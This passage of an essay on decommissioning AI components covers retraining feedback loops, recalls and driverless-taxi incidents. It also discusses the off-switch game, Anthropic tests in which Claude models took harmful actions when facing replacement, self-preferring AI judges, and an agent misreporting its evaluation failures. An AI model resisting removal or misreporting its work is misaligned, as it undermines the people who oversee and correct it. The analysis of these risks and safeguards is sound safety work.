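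An approver who trusts these records might retire a good program. A successor trained on the same records would learn that such patients have a 20% risk. If the hospital gives extra care only above a risk of 30%, the successor wouldn't trigger it, and the rate of deterioration would return to 40 in every 100. A third version, trained on those results, would learn the 40% risk and bring the extra care back.

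Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analyse this pattern mathematically. They assume that analysts fit each new score to the latest records and then put it in place of the old one, and that a higher score always leads doctors to do more. If $\rho_e$ is the score in round $e$, and $h$ gives the risk that remains after doctors respond to a score, then

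$$\rho_{e+1} = h(\rho_e)$$

A higher score leads to more treatment, which lowers the remaining risk, so each new score overshoots in the opposite direction from the last. Eventually the scores either settle or swing between two values forever. They keep swinging if, near the balance point, doctors respond so strongly that raising the score by one percentage point lowers the remaining risk by at least one point.

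Settling down sounds harmless, but it can leave patients worse off. Suppose doctors treat more intensively as the score rises, so that the remaining risk is $h(\rho) = 0.4 - 0.5\rho$. The successive versions then do this:

| Score in use | Patients per 100 who deteriorate |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| 40% | 20 |
| 20% | 30 |
| 30% | 25 |
| 25% | 27.5 |
| 26.7% (settled) | 26.7 |

The settled score is accurate: it predicts that 26.7% of patients will deteriorate, and 26.7% do. But under the first score, which looked wrong by a factor of two, only 20% deteriorated. A hospital whose acceptance test compares predictions with outcomes would therefore pick the wrong version. The first score did lead to more treatment, so a hospital short of staff might still prefer the settled one, but it should know that it is making that choice.

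Liley and colleagues also prove that a better method of fitting the score can give worse results in use. A hospital could therefore reject an update that is really an improvement.

### Simulations with hospital records

Retraining is the usual advice when a medical model loses accuracy. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, mention a sepsis detector that went out of service after the pandemic changed its patient population. The recommended solution was to retrain on broader data, but the researchers suspected that retraining could make things worse. They tested this in simulations using data from 130,000 patients in two large hospital systems.

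In one simulation, a model predicted which intensive-care patients would die. The researchers divided the records into ten periods, trained the model on one, ran it on the next and then retrained it. Whenever a correct alarm saved a simulated patient, they changed the recorded outcome from death to survival.

Even when only 5% of correct alarms saved a life, a single retraining cut specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. Among 1,000 patients who were going to survive, that means 730 false alarms instead of 560. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, like the successor in the worked example. The simulation also let 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly cleared come to harm from neglect, so the saved lives may not explain the whole drop in specificity.

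A model can also spoil the records used to train a different model. In another simulation, a program that warned of kidney injury was already in use when the hospital trained a new model to predict death. Changing 18 of the 1,074 deaths in the training records to survivals, to represent patients saved by the warnings, lowered the new model's specificity from 0.63 to 0.58. An impact analysis for one component therefore has to identify which other components have influenced the same records.

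*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) examines a feedback loop that runs in the opposite direction. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors who trust it may switch from treatment to palliative care, and the patient then dies. The next version of the model learns from data in which the wrong prediction appears correct.

The records could make a model look much more precise than it is. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 would die whatever the doctors did. A model flags 80 of these, along with 180 of the 900 who would have lived. Its true precision is 80 in 260, or 31%. If doctors followed every alarm and every flagged patient died, the records would show a precision of 100%.

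Adam and colleagues simulated this with 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. Their models started with a false-positive rate of 20%, and when the simulated doctors trusted every prediction, the rate rose with each update. In one of these tests, an approver who checked only the AUC, a common measure of accuracy, would have missed the problem. The AUC hardly changed because it measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, and the ranking stayed about the same while more and more patients ended up on the wrong side of the cut-off.

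The loop can even make a hospital better off not updating its model at all. With clean records, a model retrained every year did much better than one left unchanged after 1997, but with the loop in place, the unchanged model did better.

This is a worst case, as Adam and colleagues acknowledge. Real doctors ignore some alarms, and the false-positive rate rose more slowly when the simulated doctors also ignored some. Still, the two loops together complicate decisions about replacement, because a program that prevents harm looks worse than it is, while one that causes harm can look better.

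### Finding evidence the old model has not touched

Adam and colleagues suggest testing for their kind of loop by checking whether the share of recorded deaths that the model had predicted rises significantly after the model enters service. In the calculation above, this share would rise from 80% (80 of 100 deaths) to 93% (260 of 280), which a manager could easily mistake for a success.

Repairing the training data is harder. Adam and colleagues got the best results by discarding every new patient whom the old model had flagged. In an intensive-care simulation, Vaid and colleagues tried leaving out the patients whose alarms doctors had acted on, or marking those patients in the data, but neither remedy restored the lost specificity. Whether a remedy works seems to depend on the feedback loop, so a manufacturer should test it on its own data before relying on it.

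Monitoring has the same difficulty. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple approach that follows only untreated patients, whose outcomes the model has not altered. In the worked example, this approach would have nobody to follow, because doctors treated all 100 patients. When doctors leave some flagged patients untreated, they probably choose the ones who look healthiest.

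One solution Liley and colleagues discuss is a "hold-out" set, a group of patients whose care the score does not influence. This would give the clearest evidence, but some patients in the group would be harmed. In the worked example, holding out 100 patients whom the program would have flagged means that 20 more of them deteriorate. Hospitals could reduce the harm by holding out fewer patients, or by doing so only before a major replacement, but they couldn't avoid it entirely.

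The problem still gets too little attention. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, warn that updates can amplify a model's errors unless developers work to prevent it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) finds that developers often build and validate such models without accounting for how treatment affects outcomes.

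These studies all concern medical predictions, but similar reasoning applies to industrial components:

- A program predicts that a pump will fail, and technicians replace the pump. It never fails, so the alarm looks false.
- A gas detector misses a small leak that nobody else notices. The recording goes into the archive as background noise, and a successor trained on the archive learns to ignore that sound.
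- An AI controller keeps a tank between 40 and 80 cm. Its logs contain almost nothing about what happens at 90 cm, which is where a successor would most need to act correctly.

Locking the old model doesn't prevent any of this, because the distortion is in the records, not the model's parameters. A plant can reduce it by logging what people did after each alarm, and by testing the successor on cases that the old component did not select or label. For the gas detector, the plant could release a known amount of gas at a known place and record the sound.

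### When the outgoing model judges its successor

Language models can also bias these decisions, because they tend to prefer their own work. A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that greater capability does not reduce this self-preference and can increase it. Waiting for more capable models will therefore not solve the problem.

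A moderate bias can reverse a decision. Suppose operators plan to replace the language model that summarises a control room's alarms, and the old model compares 1,000 of its own summaries with the successor's. The successor's summary is better in 600 cases and the old model's in 400. If the old model wrongly picks its own summary in 20% of the cases it should lose, the successor wins only 480 comparisons and the old model wins 520. Any bias above one in six would reverse the result. Hiding which model wrote each summary may not help much, since a model can still favour a familiar style.

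Even an unbiased model may not be good enough at testing its successor. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that the group expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra evaluated other models. It set the limit on how much text they could use too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Nothing suggests that GPT-6 Astra was protecting its position. If an outgoing model made the same mistake in a handover test, a sound successor could fail, and the outgoing model would stay in service.

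A model's summary of its own work also needs checking. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents achieved at most 15% of that technique's performance gains, and the subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

Bias can also favour the successor. Manufacturers sometimes train a new model on an old one's output, and the new model can reproduce the old one's tendencies. If the old model left low-priority alarms out of its summaries, a successor trained on those summaries would probably leave them out too. The hospital loop, in which false alarms come true, passes on errors similarly, because the next version learns the old model's mistakes as correct answers.

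An old model is a poor judge of habits it shares with its successor. Tech Times mentions "preference leakage", a judge model's bias towards models trained on its own output or that of a closely related model. In the control room, the old model would approve summaries that omit low-priority alarms, and an engineer who reviewed only the cases where the two models disagreed would never see the omission. Checking a random sample of the other cases against the original alarm list would probably reveal it.

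These findings support the rule that assessors must be independent of the work, but the findings on self-preference concern only language models that judge text. A gas detector's network cannot express a preference between two detectors, although engineers can still bias a test by using the network's old alarms as the correct answers.

### The off-switch game

A component that plans its actions could also interfere with its own removal. Some people argue that a machine will not resist being switched off unless someone programs it to. Others reply that nearly any goal gives it a reason to resist, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines this dispute with a simple game between a robot and a human.

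The robot is considering an action. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure how good the action would be.

If the human always judges correctly, waiting is never worse for the robot than its other options. Waiting is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, because the human will stop the action only when stopping it helps.

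Real people make mistakes, so suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth $9 - 2 = 7$ on average. Let $e$ be the probability that the human makes the wrong choice, whether the action is good or bad. Switching off is worth 0, so waiting is worth

$$0.9 \times 10(1-e) + 0.1 \times (-20)e = 9 - 11e$$

The robot gains by waiting only if $9 - 11e > 7$, that is, if the human errs less than about 18% of the time.

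Now suppose the robot is 99% sure that the action is good. Acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth $9.9 - 10.1e$, so waiting is better only if the human errs less than 2% of the time. If the robot is completely certain, any chance of human error gives it a reason to bypass the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which reworks the game, summarises the original result as showing that a robot has less incentive to allow the switch-off if it is too certain of what the human wants and knows the human to be irrational.

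The robot's confidence is most dangerous when it is mistaken, because the robot may then bypass a human who would have improved the result. Suppose the action has a 90% chance of being good, the robot estimates 99%, and the human errs 10% of the time. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 7.9 and acting immediately is worth 7. But the robot calculates 8.9 for waiting and 9.7 for acting, so it acts without waiting.

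I can drop my assumption that people err equally often in both directions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues more realistically assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

In their version, the robot in the first example would still gain by waiting for a human who stopped about 20% of good actions, as long as that human allowed only about 6% of bad ones.

"The Off-Switch Game" also describes a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, a case in which the robot should not defer to its passenger. Showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible. The car's designers decide that the passenger is unfit to use the switch, and a plant should likewise decide in advance who may remove a model. A supporter of self-managed handover could argue that a tired shift supervisor sometimes resembles the toddler, but the model should not be left to judge the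 supervisor's competence during the night shift.

The game also applies to replacement if the action is "stay in service". The human's error rate is then how often people remove good components or keep bad ones, and distorted records raise it. If the approver believes a program's precision is 20% when it is 40%, a planning component with better information would have a reason to distrust the approver. But the component's confidence may also come from distorted records, so the better response is to let it submit its information and to correct the records.

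The game describes an ideal reasoner whose goal is to satisfy the human's preferences. It doesn't show how often real systems reason this way, and a component with a different goal wouldn't have the robot's reason to wait. The game also doesn't apply to the gas detector or the tank's controller, unless their designers have given them a way to represent their own removal and plan around it. The safest design for a component that can plan makes it unable to bypass people, as the reactor's separate switch does.

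### Tests of models that face replacement

Experiments on how AI systems respond to replacement have used language models acting as agents, which can use tools and take several steps towards a goal. In Anthropic's tests, some Claude models responded to replacement with harmful actions. The tests show that such responses are possible, but not that they are common in ordinary use.

One objection is that such tests are artificial. If researchers design a scenario that leaves the model no harmless way to object, a harmful action is weak evidence of what a model would do if it could message its supervisor. A model might also misread conflicting instructions. If it is told to finish a task and also that it will be shut down, it may carry on because it considers the task more important, not because it aims to survive.

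Defenders of the tests can reply that a plant might create the same situation by accident, for example by scheduling a model's removal halfway through a job it has orders to complete. The reason for the behaviour also makes little difference to the reactor's safety, because a model that keeps control of the cooling valve after misunderstanding an instruction is as dangerous as one that does so to avoid being removed.

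Extreme tests can be useful, and engineers routinely test pressure vessels above their working pressure. But they know how the two pressures relate. Nobody has a similar way to convert results from a staged scenario to a normal week in a control room, so a failure rate from one can't serve as an estimate for the other. The reply therefore justifies precautions, but not a prediction of how often a plant's model would misbehave.

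Models' stated attitudes toward retirement are even weaker evidence, because they do not show what a model would do with access to a plant's tools.

A plant can learn more by testing its own model on its own tasks, in a simulator that controls no real equipment. Engineers could give the model 300 maintenance jobs in two versions that are identical except that the maintenance plan in one schedules the model's removal. If the model leaves out a required step in 12 jobs when its removal is scheduled and in 3 when it is not, the engineers should investigate, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. If it leaves out a step in 12 jobs in both versions, the model is unreliable, but there is no sign that the prospect of removal affects it.

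Even if the model completes 3,000 independent jobs without a harmful action, the engineers can be only about 95% confident that the true rate of harmful actions is below 1 in 1,000 under the same conditions. That only just reaches the upper limit for a SIL 3 function, and it applies to the plant only if the model behaves the same way there as in the simulator, which it may not do if it recognises the simulator.

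## Whether manufacturers, operators and regulators can use their authority in practice

Engineers can prevent a model from controlling its own removal, but someone still has to notice that it should be removed and have a replacement ready. Manufacturers, operators and regulators may have the legal power to act and still act too late. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from hospitals and driverless taxis.

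### Noticing that a component has got worse

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts from a widely used sepsis model because nurses reported getting too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at 24 hospitals. The model flagged 9% of patients a day three weeks before the first COVID-19 cases and 21% three weeks after. By then the hospitals had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts. Wong and colleagues did not check whether the alerts were correct, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so the model may have worked as designed. Pausing the alerts was still reasonable if the nurses could not keep up.

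Missed cases are much harder to notice, because doctors are unlikely to complain about a reminder that never appeared. The University of Pennsylvania's health system has a program that predicts cancer patients' risk of death and prompts doctors to discuss treatment and end-of-life wishes with them. During the pandemic, it became 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die and failed hundreds of times to prompt doctors, according to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*. A routine technical check revealed the decline.

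Finding missed cases takes regular measurement, which many hospitals do only in part. The US government's health technology office (ASTP, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those hospitals, 79% monitored or evaluated it after installation, according to Healthcare Dive, but ASTP found that fewer did so for all or most of their models. Audits can also take a lot of staff time. At Stanford, auditing two models took 115 working hours over eight to ten months.

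A decline is even harder to detect when a hospital has few cases. Suppose a model that should find 90% of patients with some disease starts finding only 80%, and the hospital sees ten such patients a month. The hospital could raise an alarm if the model misses at least 16 of 100 patients. This rule would catch the drop about 87% of the time and give a false alarm about 4% of the time, but collecting 100 cases takes ten months. A manufacturer with data from 50 such hospitals would have 100 cases in six days. However, if the model got worse at only one of the 50, the overall share of missed cases would rise from 10% to 10.2%, and the manufacturer would see nothing unusual. Hospitals and manufacturers both need to monitor, because each can detect a decline that the other would miss.

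Even after someone finds a fault, it may be nobody's job to respond. The sepsis model that Michigan paused came from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, and ran at hundreds of hospitals. Liu (2026), in *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software*, describes an outside test in which the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Publishing that result did not oblige Epic or any hospital to respond by a particular date. Epic eventually replaced the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that the new version distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it fairly well, but its performance varied a lot between institutions and it still gave many false alarms.

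Liu proposes naming in advance who must respond to each kind of warning and what triggers that duty. This is sensible, but Liu makes both the manufacturer's quality unit and the hospital responsible for responding to a decline in performance, so each can wait for the other. A written procedure should specify which of them responds first and how soon.

Hospitals sometimes retire models without a crisis. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes a health system that dropped a program for predicting busy days in the emergency department because it had hired enough staff not to need the forecast. By contrast, John Muir Health in California kept several disappointing AI pilots because the vendors kept improving them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25*. Waiting does little harm in a pilot,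 but the promise of a better version does not justify leaving a poor one in a safety function.

### Medical recalls often come without a public warning

Recalls partly show how manufacturers and the FDA use their powers. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recall events among 950 AI devices. Manufacturers attributed 109 of them to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost functions. Seventy-nine (43.4%) took place within a year of the device's clearance. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. An open recall may include devices that are no longer faulty.

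Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for factors such as medical specialty and type of company. Better testing before approval might therefore have prevented some recalls, though the study cannot prove it. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so the figures omit faults fixed that way.

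Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, but this includes any time before a fault appeared, so it doesn't measure how quickly anyone reacted. Ren and colleagues also searched the American database of adverse events and the safety notices of 18 European countries, and found nothing in either for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They matched records by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some. Even so, a regulator that waited for such reports would probably have had no warning about many of these devices.

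Among the recalled devices that had reports, the most common problem was use that differed from what the manufacturer expected (12 devices), followed by faults in the software's operation (11). A hospital is better placed than the manufacturer to find out that it is using a model in the wrong way, because retesting the model in the manufacturer's laboratory would not reveal this.

### Driverless taxis: limits arrive faster than fixes

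In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, suspended Cruise's permits 22 days later. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise no longer holds a permit for commercial deployment or driverless testing.

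Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has acted before the regulators in several later cases. Its software has long included a feature that keeps its cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. In September 2025, Waymo rolled out a release that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The new predictions sometimes made a car that had stopped for a school bus treat itself as blocking the bus, so it drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. The account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) is a good example for impact analysis, because the old feature became dangerous only when engineers changed a different part. (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety.)

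Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report, according to Michigan Public (2025). Waymo installed new software on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November but did not decide on a formal recall until 2 December. The company knew of no collisions.

Waymo's update reached the whole fleet quickly, but it may not have solved the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it. The review is meant to establish whether the later incidents had other causes.

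NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo's cars had trouble with freeway construction zones. Waymo then restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and all its driverless vehicles had new software by 29 June.

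On 5 November, three more cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). This time the DMV intervened, banning Waymo from the state's freeways as of 11 November and citing repeated incursions despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in every market, although the order applied only in California. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* calls the halt the second of its kind in the state in 2026. Later that month, two recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). A remedy for the closed-lane fault was still in development, according to The Machine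 Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

| Fault | First restriction or fix | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise taxi drags a pedestrian, 2023 | The DMV suspends its permits | 22 days after the accident |
| Waymo cars pass school buses, 2025 | Waymo installs new software | 44 to 56 days after the first known event |
| Waymo cars enter closed freeway lanes, May 2026 | Waymo restricts freeway driving | 1 day; new software took 29 to 42 days |
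| Waymo cars enter another closure, November 2026 | The DMV bans freeway driving | 6 days |

Restricting use was much faster than repairing the software, and it did not require anyone to understand the fault first. Waymo also restricted use in spring 2026, in response to a problem with flooded roads. That recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. All of them had tighter weather limits and new maps by 20 April, while NHTSA listed the permanent remedy as still in development. A third option was to return to an older version of the software, as with the A320, but this depended on having an older version that was trusted. A car has no such version if the fault has been in its software for years. Waymo's construction-zone recall, for example, covered software going back to March 2022.

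Waymo could move quickly because it owns the cars and needs no one's permission to update them. But it also has no separate operator that can refuse a bad release, as US airlines did with Boeing's software, so outsiders have to provide that check. New California rules let police, firefighters and other emergency officials direct a driverless fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. This power only keeps cars out of one area, and it belongs to officials who can see the danger.

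### When the fallback has lost its skill

A self-driving car can stop using freeways, but a hospital that switches off a diagnostic program still has to make diagnoses. It then has to rely on doctors, who may have become worse at diagnosis while the program was doing it for them.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced AI for the procedure in late 2021. The AI points out possible polyps on the video during the examination. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors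 had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The headline of KFF Health News' *After Using AI To Help Spot Cancer, Doctors’ Own Skills Faded* is more definite than the study's design supports. The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never used AI. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more rushed or seen different patients. Even with AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. Something other than lost skill may therefore explain part of the drop in detection.

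If the loss of skill is real, though, it changes the decision to withdraw a model. A manager who compared the 25.3% rate with AI against the original 28.4% would conclude that the AI was making things worse and switch it off. But the doctors' current rate without AI was 22.4%, so switching it off would mean finding adenomas in about 29 fewer patients per 1,000, at least until the doctors recovered their skill. The manager needs to know how well the doctors perform without AI now, because their rate from before it was introduced can be misleading.

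Practising without the AI, which is the usual advice, may not be enough to preserve people's skills. The Polish doctors were still doing 47% of their colonoscopies unaided, so if their skill did fade, frequent practice did not prevent it. A plant that relies on operators to take over a process should therefore test how well they do it, in a simulator if necessary, and not just count their hours of practice. If the results are poor, the plant can retrain the operators before a planned removal of the AI. In an emergency it has no time to retrain them, so it should run the process more slowly or install an automatic fallback.

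### Suppliers may retire a model long before the plant

If a plant uses a model hosted on the supplier's servers, the supplier can also retire it while the plant still needs it. Anthropic's policy is to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It gave about six months' notice for Claude Opus 3, which was available for 22 months before its retirement. Safety equipment may stay in use for 10 to 30 years. If every model lasted 22 months, a plant with a 20-year life would need about ten replacements, each with its own impact analysis and tests.

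Sixty days is very little time for the plant to choose a successor, run it alongside the old model, get an independent assessment and find a safe time for the change. If the plant missed the deadline, the supplier would in effect have decided when to decommission the component. Anthropic has promised to preserve old weights, but not to keep running them for every customer, so its promise does not solve this problem.

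Armed forces have a similar problem. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) argues that a supplier can gain leverage over a customer by being able to change or withdraw a model, even if it never does so. The paper responded to a dispute in which Anthropic wanted to keep restrictions on military uses of its models and the Pentagon objected.

Wei and Shu propose that the state own a layer of software around the model, so that the model can be replaced without changing the rest of the system. This layer would send the model tasks, convert its answers to a common format, apply the state's own limits and keep the logs. The state would also control when to upgrade, be able to return to an earlier version, and plan a reduced mode of operation for times when no model is available. A model's output could not trigger a consequential action without human approval. Wei and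 Shu suggest that buyers ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

Operators of a chemical plant could usefully ask the same question, but Wei and Shu have not tested their conceptual proposal. A common format makes models easier to swap by ensuring that a new model's answers fit the system. The new model may still fail on cases that the old one handled, so it needs as much verification as before.

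There is also a good case for supplier control, which Wei and Shu do not make. A supplier can see failures at all its customers, so it may know that a version is dangerous before any one of them does. If customers can keep any version as long as they like, some will keep using one with a known fault because replacing it is inconvenient. The supplier may also be legally responsible for correcting the fault. Waymo's restrictions are the best evidence for this view, since one company could limit every car within a day.

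The problem with letting a supplier disable models remotely is that it doesn't know what is happening at each site. If it disabled a model that was controlling a reactor's cooling water, it could cause the accident it was trying to prevent. Waymo operates its own cars and knows how to take them off the freeway safely, but most suppliers don't know their customers' plants that well. A supplier should therefore be able to stop new installations of an unsafe version at once, but switch off existing ones only where the operator has confirmed that a fallback is ready. Elsewhere, the supplier should warn the operator and the regulator, and the operator should switch the model off by a fixed deadline.

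### Signatures and key switches

A written division of authority will not stop an attacker, or a model with access to the plant's network, from loading the wrong file. Signed updates are the usual technical protection. The manufacturer calculates a short digital fingerprint of the update and signs it with a secret key. The device recalculates the fingerprint, uses the matching public key to check it against the signature, and rejects the file if the check fails. Changing even one weight in a neural network would change the fingerprint, so the device would detect any change made after signing.

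A valid signature shows who released the file and that nobody has changed it since, but it does not show that the model is safe, because a manufacturer can sign a faulty release. The plant can require two signatures, one from the manufacturer and one from the plant manager, so that neither can install a version alone. An outgoing model with access to neither key could not install anything.

Many devices also refuse older software versions, even correctly signed ones, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall a version with a known weakness. The same rule would stop a plant from restoring its old version after a bad update. The manufacturer can sign the old version again under a higher version number, but this may take days, and the manufacturer may no longer be in business. The plant should get a signed fallback version before it installs the new one, and store the fallback where the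 AI component cannot reach it.

Some safety controllers also have a physical key switch. The controller runs its program with the key in the "run" position, but the program can be changed only with the key in the "program" position. Software cannot turn the key, so someone has to do it at the cabinet. The 2017 attack on the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant showed that the switch gives no protection if staff leave it in the "program" position. A plant can reduce this risk by having an alarm sound in the control room while the key is in that position, and by locking the key away after each job.

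Neither method gives the plant control over a hosted model, because the supplier can change the model on its own servers without sending the plant a file to check. If the plant's safety depends on a particular version, the plant needs a copy on its own computers.

Installing a component should be harder than removing it. It is reasonable to require two signatures and a turned key to install a new version, but a shift supervisor should be able to disconnect a dangerous one at night without finding a second person. This works only if disconnecting the component leaves the process safe, so engineers should make the switch that disconnects it also connect the fallback.

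### Which party can use each power

| Power | Party best placed to use it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the change | The operator's staff for local faults; the manufacturer for faults across many sites | Neither sees the other's evidence |
| Analyse its impact | The manufacturer for the component; the operator for the site | Trade secrets can leave gaps in the operator's analysis |
| Approve it | The regulator, or a body it supervises, for a design used at many sites; the operator for installation at its own site | Approval can delay an urgent fix |
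| Carry it out | The operator's technicians, or the manufacturer if it runs the fleet | A fast rollout spreads a bad fix equally fast |
| Verify the result | People who neither built nor installed the component | A small operator may have too few cases |
| Withdraw the component | The operator at its own site; the regulator everywhere | The fallback may be missing or out of practice |

The regulator comes last in most of these decisions because it usually learns of a fault from someone else. But it can act when a company won't, or when a company's own measures keep failing, as California did in November. It can also order all operators to act at the same time, so none loses business to a competitor still using the faulty version.

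Manufacturers and operators will sometimes disagree about a withdrawal. Suppose a manufacturer finds that its cooling controller occasionally closes a valve too far, and wants every plant to stop using it within a day. A plant with a working conventional backup can comply in minutes, but one that has let its backup fall into disrepair needs a week to fix it. The manufacturer knows more about the fault and the operator knows more about the reactor, so neither should have the final word on whether that week is acceptable. The operator should reduce the reactor's load at once and explain to the regulator why it needs the time, and the regulator should be able to order a shutdown if the explanation is poor.
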